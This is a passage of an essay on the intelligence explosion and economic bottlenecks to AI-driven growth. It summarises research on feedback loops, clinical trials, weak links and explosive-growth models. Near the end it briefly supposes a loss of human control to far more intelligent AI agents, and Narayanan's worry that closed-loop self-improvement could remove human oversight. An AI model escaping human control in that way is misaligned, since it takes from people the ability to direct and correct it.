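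Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This makes it more plausible that AI could improve a great deal through better software alone. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

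### How strong the loop is

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepted that AI was helping to improve itself but estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He thinks this applies even if AI does all the research.

On the simplest reading of Naam's estimate, an improvement of 10 points today leads to only 1 or 2 more, which lead to less than half a point after that, and so on. These gains add up to between 11.1 and 12.5 points. AI's help therefore adds 11 to 25 percent to the progress that people and chips produce, and progress stops when people and chips stop contributing. If 10 points led to 10 more, the total would grow without limit.

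Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that gains in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace of progress. Better AI may be necessary to stop progress from slowing, in which case AI could contribute more every year without any acceleration. Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration, but warned that the data were poor and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

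METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, contradicts him about acceleration, at least at Anthropic. His main estimate could still be right, because a weak loop can speed up progress if its other inputs grow quickly enough. Cotra agrees with part of his argument, since in Cotra's model AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed.

The threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, described earlier, allows a rough comparison. For acceleration to sustain itself there, a gain of one ECI point had to make research about 15 percent more productive. If Cotra's tenfold gain came entirely from one year's rise of 29 points, each point made researchers about 8 percent more productive. A loop five to ten times too weak would need a figure between about 1.5 and 3 percent. Cotra's number is well above Naam's range but still below the threshold. (The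 AECI and the ECI may not have identical scales, and the gain per point may be rising, so this is only a rough guide.)

Davidson, whose model of automated research appeared earlier, reached a similar conclusion by splitting the loop into stages. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He is a little more confident that extra labour speeds up research despite limited computing, and that extra research leads to better AI. Davidson calls this a "moderate update towards an intelligence explosion" and says it "still could go either way". He made a much larger change to his forecast of when AI will be able to do all AI research, which he now expects sooner.

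Researchers usually estimate the strength of the last stage by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. A ratio above 1 corresponds to *λ* greater than *β* in Jones's equation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about sixfold a year. If research inputs tripled each year, the ratio would be about 1.6, and the loop could sustain itself. If they grew tenfold, it would be about 0.8, and the loop would fade. Outsiders don't know how fast research inputs grow, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use for experiments.

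Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that growth in computing can also inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress, because some algorithms help only a little in small models but a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing as it used in 2025. Its old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match that model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tests them at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

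Davidson considers this a small correction, as long as companies measure progress every few months. It could still matter if the ratio is close to 1. In the example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, which would lower a ratio of 1.3 to just below 1.

He therefore asks AI companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. These results, combined with figures for staff, AI labour and computing for experiments, would give a much better estimate of whether the loop can sustain itself. A direct test would keep a company's chips and human staff fixed for several generations of models and measure whether each generation still brought a larger gain than the last or took less time to develop. No company is likely to run that test while its competitors keep buying chips.

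## Whether faster AI would speed up everything else

Even very rapid progress in AI would cause a discontinuity in human history only if it changed a great deal outside AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats this wider change as a separate claim from rapid progress in AI itself. Many people who expect self-improving AI also expect it to transform the world very soon after it arrives, although electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. The main reason to doubt such a fast transformation is that AI can speed up thinking, but most projects also require building, testing and waiting.

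### When half the work gets a thousand times faster

Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of design and calculation followed by five years of physical tests. If AI makes the design and calculation a thousand times faster, that work takes less than two days, but the whole project still takes just over five years, about half the original time. Making the design and calculation a million times faster would save less than two more days.

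The result is very different if machines can speed up the tests too. In every row of the table, design work is a thousand times faster.

| Speed of the physical tests | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 years | 2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 years | 4 times |
| 10 times | 6 months | 20 times |
| 100 times | 20 days | 180 times |
| 1,000 times | 4 days | 1,000 times |

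When only part of a project is automated, the remaining work limits how quickly it can finish. If a project consists of five years of testing, and machines do nine-tenths of it a thousand times faster while the last tenth takes as long as before, the project still takes about six months.

A laboratory could also run more projects at once. With enough staff and equipment to test ten times as many designs, it would get ten times as many results a year, though each would still take five years. That would help a lot with independent projects but much less where each discovery builds on the last, just as a long generation time limits an intelligence explosion no matter how many AI researchers there are.

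### The pace of a clinical trial

An AI that designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by only two days. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. Most of those eleven months went on making and testing it, including a trial with 30,000 volunteers in which researchers had to wait for enough people to fall ill.

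But eleven months was extremely fast, since vaccines have often taken ten years or more. Governments paid for production before the results were in, and companies overlapped stages that they normally do one after another. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from money and caution rather than biology, and people can reduce it without AI. They can't remove all of it this way, though. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, someone has to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

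AI could also make trials more productive without making them shorter. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

Laboratories are already automating the slow physical work in simpler experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a September 2026 paper, describes laboratories that offer physical experiments as services a program can order, and predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they remove such bottlenecks. *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech, reports on a $20 million project at Northwestern University in which AI designs proteins and automated equipment makes and tests them. The project aims to test more than 300,000 proteins in four years.

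Proteins in a dish are among the easier things to test. The Stanford data scientist James Zou says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

### More ideas than scientists can test

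A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that the bottleneck is already moving. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week.

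About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Hall, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

Doing 40 hours of work in 33 can raise a scientist's output by about 21 percent, which is useful but far from a scientific explosion. Checking reduces the gain, because 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the AI's output. The figures are also self-reported, and programmers in METR's experiment misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

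Discovery can continue while the backlog grows. DeepTech reports that more than 80 percent of the scientists thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years. A laboratory with a hundred ideas and time to test ten can also choose better ones than a laboratory with only ten ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was optimistic about AI helping with that choice, although the study did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to pick safer projects, which could make the extra output less valuable.

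Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November, classified 207,000 research sessions and used an economic model to explore how far AI might raise research output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results as roughly a doubling in computational fields with today's technology, and at most a 16-fold increase if AI does every step that isn't physical. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These results are scenarios rather than forecasts. In the simple arithmetic of the ten-year project, a 16-fold speed-up means that about 6 percent of the work is still as slow as before.

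Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are hardly a neutral sample, and the 98 percent figure doesn't show how much faster discovery would get.

### Weak links in the economy

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used live music to illustrate a bottleneck. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did when it was written. So as manufactured goods get cheaper, live music and other services that still need as much human time as before get relatively more expensive.

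Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, producing anything requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another. When machines make some tasks very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the rest. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

The simplest case works like the ten-year project. If machines do a share *s* of the economy's work, measured by its cost, and do it instantly and for free, output rises to

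1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. Automating half of all work would double output. A tenfold increase would require automating 90 percent of it, and a hundredfold increase 99 percent.

This formula also shows how steady automation could lead either to ordinary growth or to a singularity. If machines take over 2 percent of the *remaining* work each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year for ever. If they instead take over 2 percent of the *original* work each year, nothing is left for people after 50 years, and output in year *t* is 1/(1 − 0.02*t*). That is a hyperbolic curve. Output doubles in 25 years, reaches ten times its starting level after 45, and has no finite value in year 50. (No real machine works instantly and for free, so something else would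 stop the growth first.)

The outcome depends on whether machines eventually do all the work. If 1 percent of it stays as slow as before, output in this example can rise at most a hundredfold. Aghion and his co-authors found that automation could produce either steady growth or a singularity, depending on which tasks machines can do and how easily one task can replace another.

Charles Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but slowly at first. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls the tasks not yet automated "weak links" and argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of them. His best evidence is that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*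 (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, knowing how cheap computing would become, would have predicted that the US economy would simply keep growing by 2 percent a year.

The precedent is strong, but computers left most thinking to people. They could invert a matrix very quickly, as Jones notes, but a person had to decide which one. An AI that could also make that decision would remove a weak link that faster chips left in place.

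Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to measure these effects in US data. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly. They estimated that automation accounted for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

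The resulting forecasts vary enormously. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where all machines improve as quickly as computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. The economy would double in about 35 years at 2 percent growth, in less than six at 13 percent, and in two years and eight months at 30 percent.

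Both sides accept that some slow tasks act as weak links, limiting overall progress, but they disagree about how long these will last. Past data can't settle the question, because no machine has yet been able to do most of the tasks that people still perform.

### The case for explosive growth

The most careful published argument on the other side is probably *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. In their argument, AI would restart Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology, which broke down when people began to have fewer children. A richer economy could build more AI workers as fast as it could make chips and robots, and those workers would produce both goods and ideas.

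If machines can do every job, doubling the number of machines, including the AI systems that serve as workers, roughly doubles output. If the extra workers also improve technology, output more than doubles, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Growth can then be super-exponential even if the improvement in technology is fairly modest.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. If AI could do everything except lay pipes and care for patients, people would still have to do that slower work, and the feedback loop would be much weaker.

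In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, the four years between the splitting of uranium and the first nuclear reactor would have lasted about five months. They also distinguish a technology explosion from an industrial one, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. An industrial explosion would speed up the slow half of the ten-year project. Its pace would depend on how long a robot factory takes to produce another, and nobody has built one that does so without people.

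### Testing for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that such growth was coming. He argued that whether it comes depends on how easily information and computing can replace everything else. If they can do so easily, capital should take a rising share of income, computers and software should make up a rising share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up.

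Most of his tests were negative. In particular, productivity growth had not sped up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but at those rates the economy was still many decades from a singularity. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are little evidence of what it will do, but anyone could run the same tests again.

The tests may also give little warning. In the example where automation is complete after 50 years, growth starts at 2 percent a year and is still only 2.5 percent after ten years and 4 percent after 25. Ordinary booms and recessions could hide the early part of that acceleration.

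Jones puts US growth at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, describes recent productivity growth as fairly strong but "nothing really amazing", and says most people live much as they did before. This is evidence against the idea that the AI of 2026 transforms an economy immediately, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do most of the remaining work.

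### What would count as a discontinuity

One way to define the break is by economic growth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling now takes about 25 years. Doubling in four would require growth of 19 percent a year, which is more than even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Anyone can check whether this definition has been met, but history can change enormously without a sharp bend in the growth figures. The same article shows British output rising in a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

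Thorstad separates claims about economic growth from the hypothesis he attacks, and thinks the growth claims deserve serious consideration. The discontinuity he has in mind is a loss of control, after which human destiny depends on artificial agents far more intelligent than people. An economy could grow by 13 percent a year without such a loss of control, which could also happen while growth was still slow.

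Scott Aaronson asks whether people could still understand what was going on. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post, he doubted that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Any computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and he suspected that minds were similar. A mind that ran ten thousand times as fast as ours would be extraordinary, but we could still follow its history by playing it in "extreme slow motion". (He also guessed then that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, which now looks far too pessimistic, but the distinction doesn't depend on the date.)

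In practice, people may be unable to keep up with a much faster mind. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, and a person would need ten thousand years to follow one year of its work. Mathematicians already face a mild form of this problem. DeepTech reports that Terence Tao worries about "proof indigestion", which happens when AI produces correct proofs faster than people can understand them, even though people could understand any one of the proofs.

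The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect AI to cause a discontinuity in the near future, because people and institutions adopt a technology at their own pace, however quickly it improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took almost forty years to raise productivity because factories had to reorganize around it.

Narayanan has since made the stronger prediction that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity. He points to software, where many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code but deliver products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he worries that fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove it.

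His software example fits the arithmetic of the ten-year project very well. It is less certain that people will keep doing the work between the tasks. Deciding what a program should do was once entirely a person's job, but AI agents now do part of it. Competition would also push companies to replace people in roles that machines could fill. AI can also help people reorganize a factory, which electricity could not do.

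Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, notes that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters is about whether self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion and thinks it may distract from more important questions, since very capable AI would matter with or without one.

Jones's weak-link argument gives one reason to agree. A chain works only if every link holds, so the benefits of AI may have to wait for the slowest task, but breaking a single link can cause harm. The space shuttle Challenger had more than two million parts, and the failure of one rubber seal destroyed it. Jones warns that someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That would not require runaway acceleration or progress in other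 fields.
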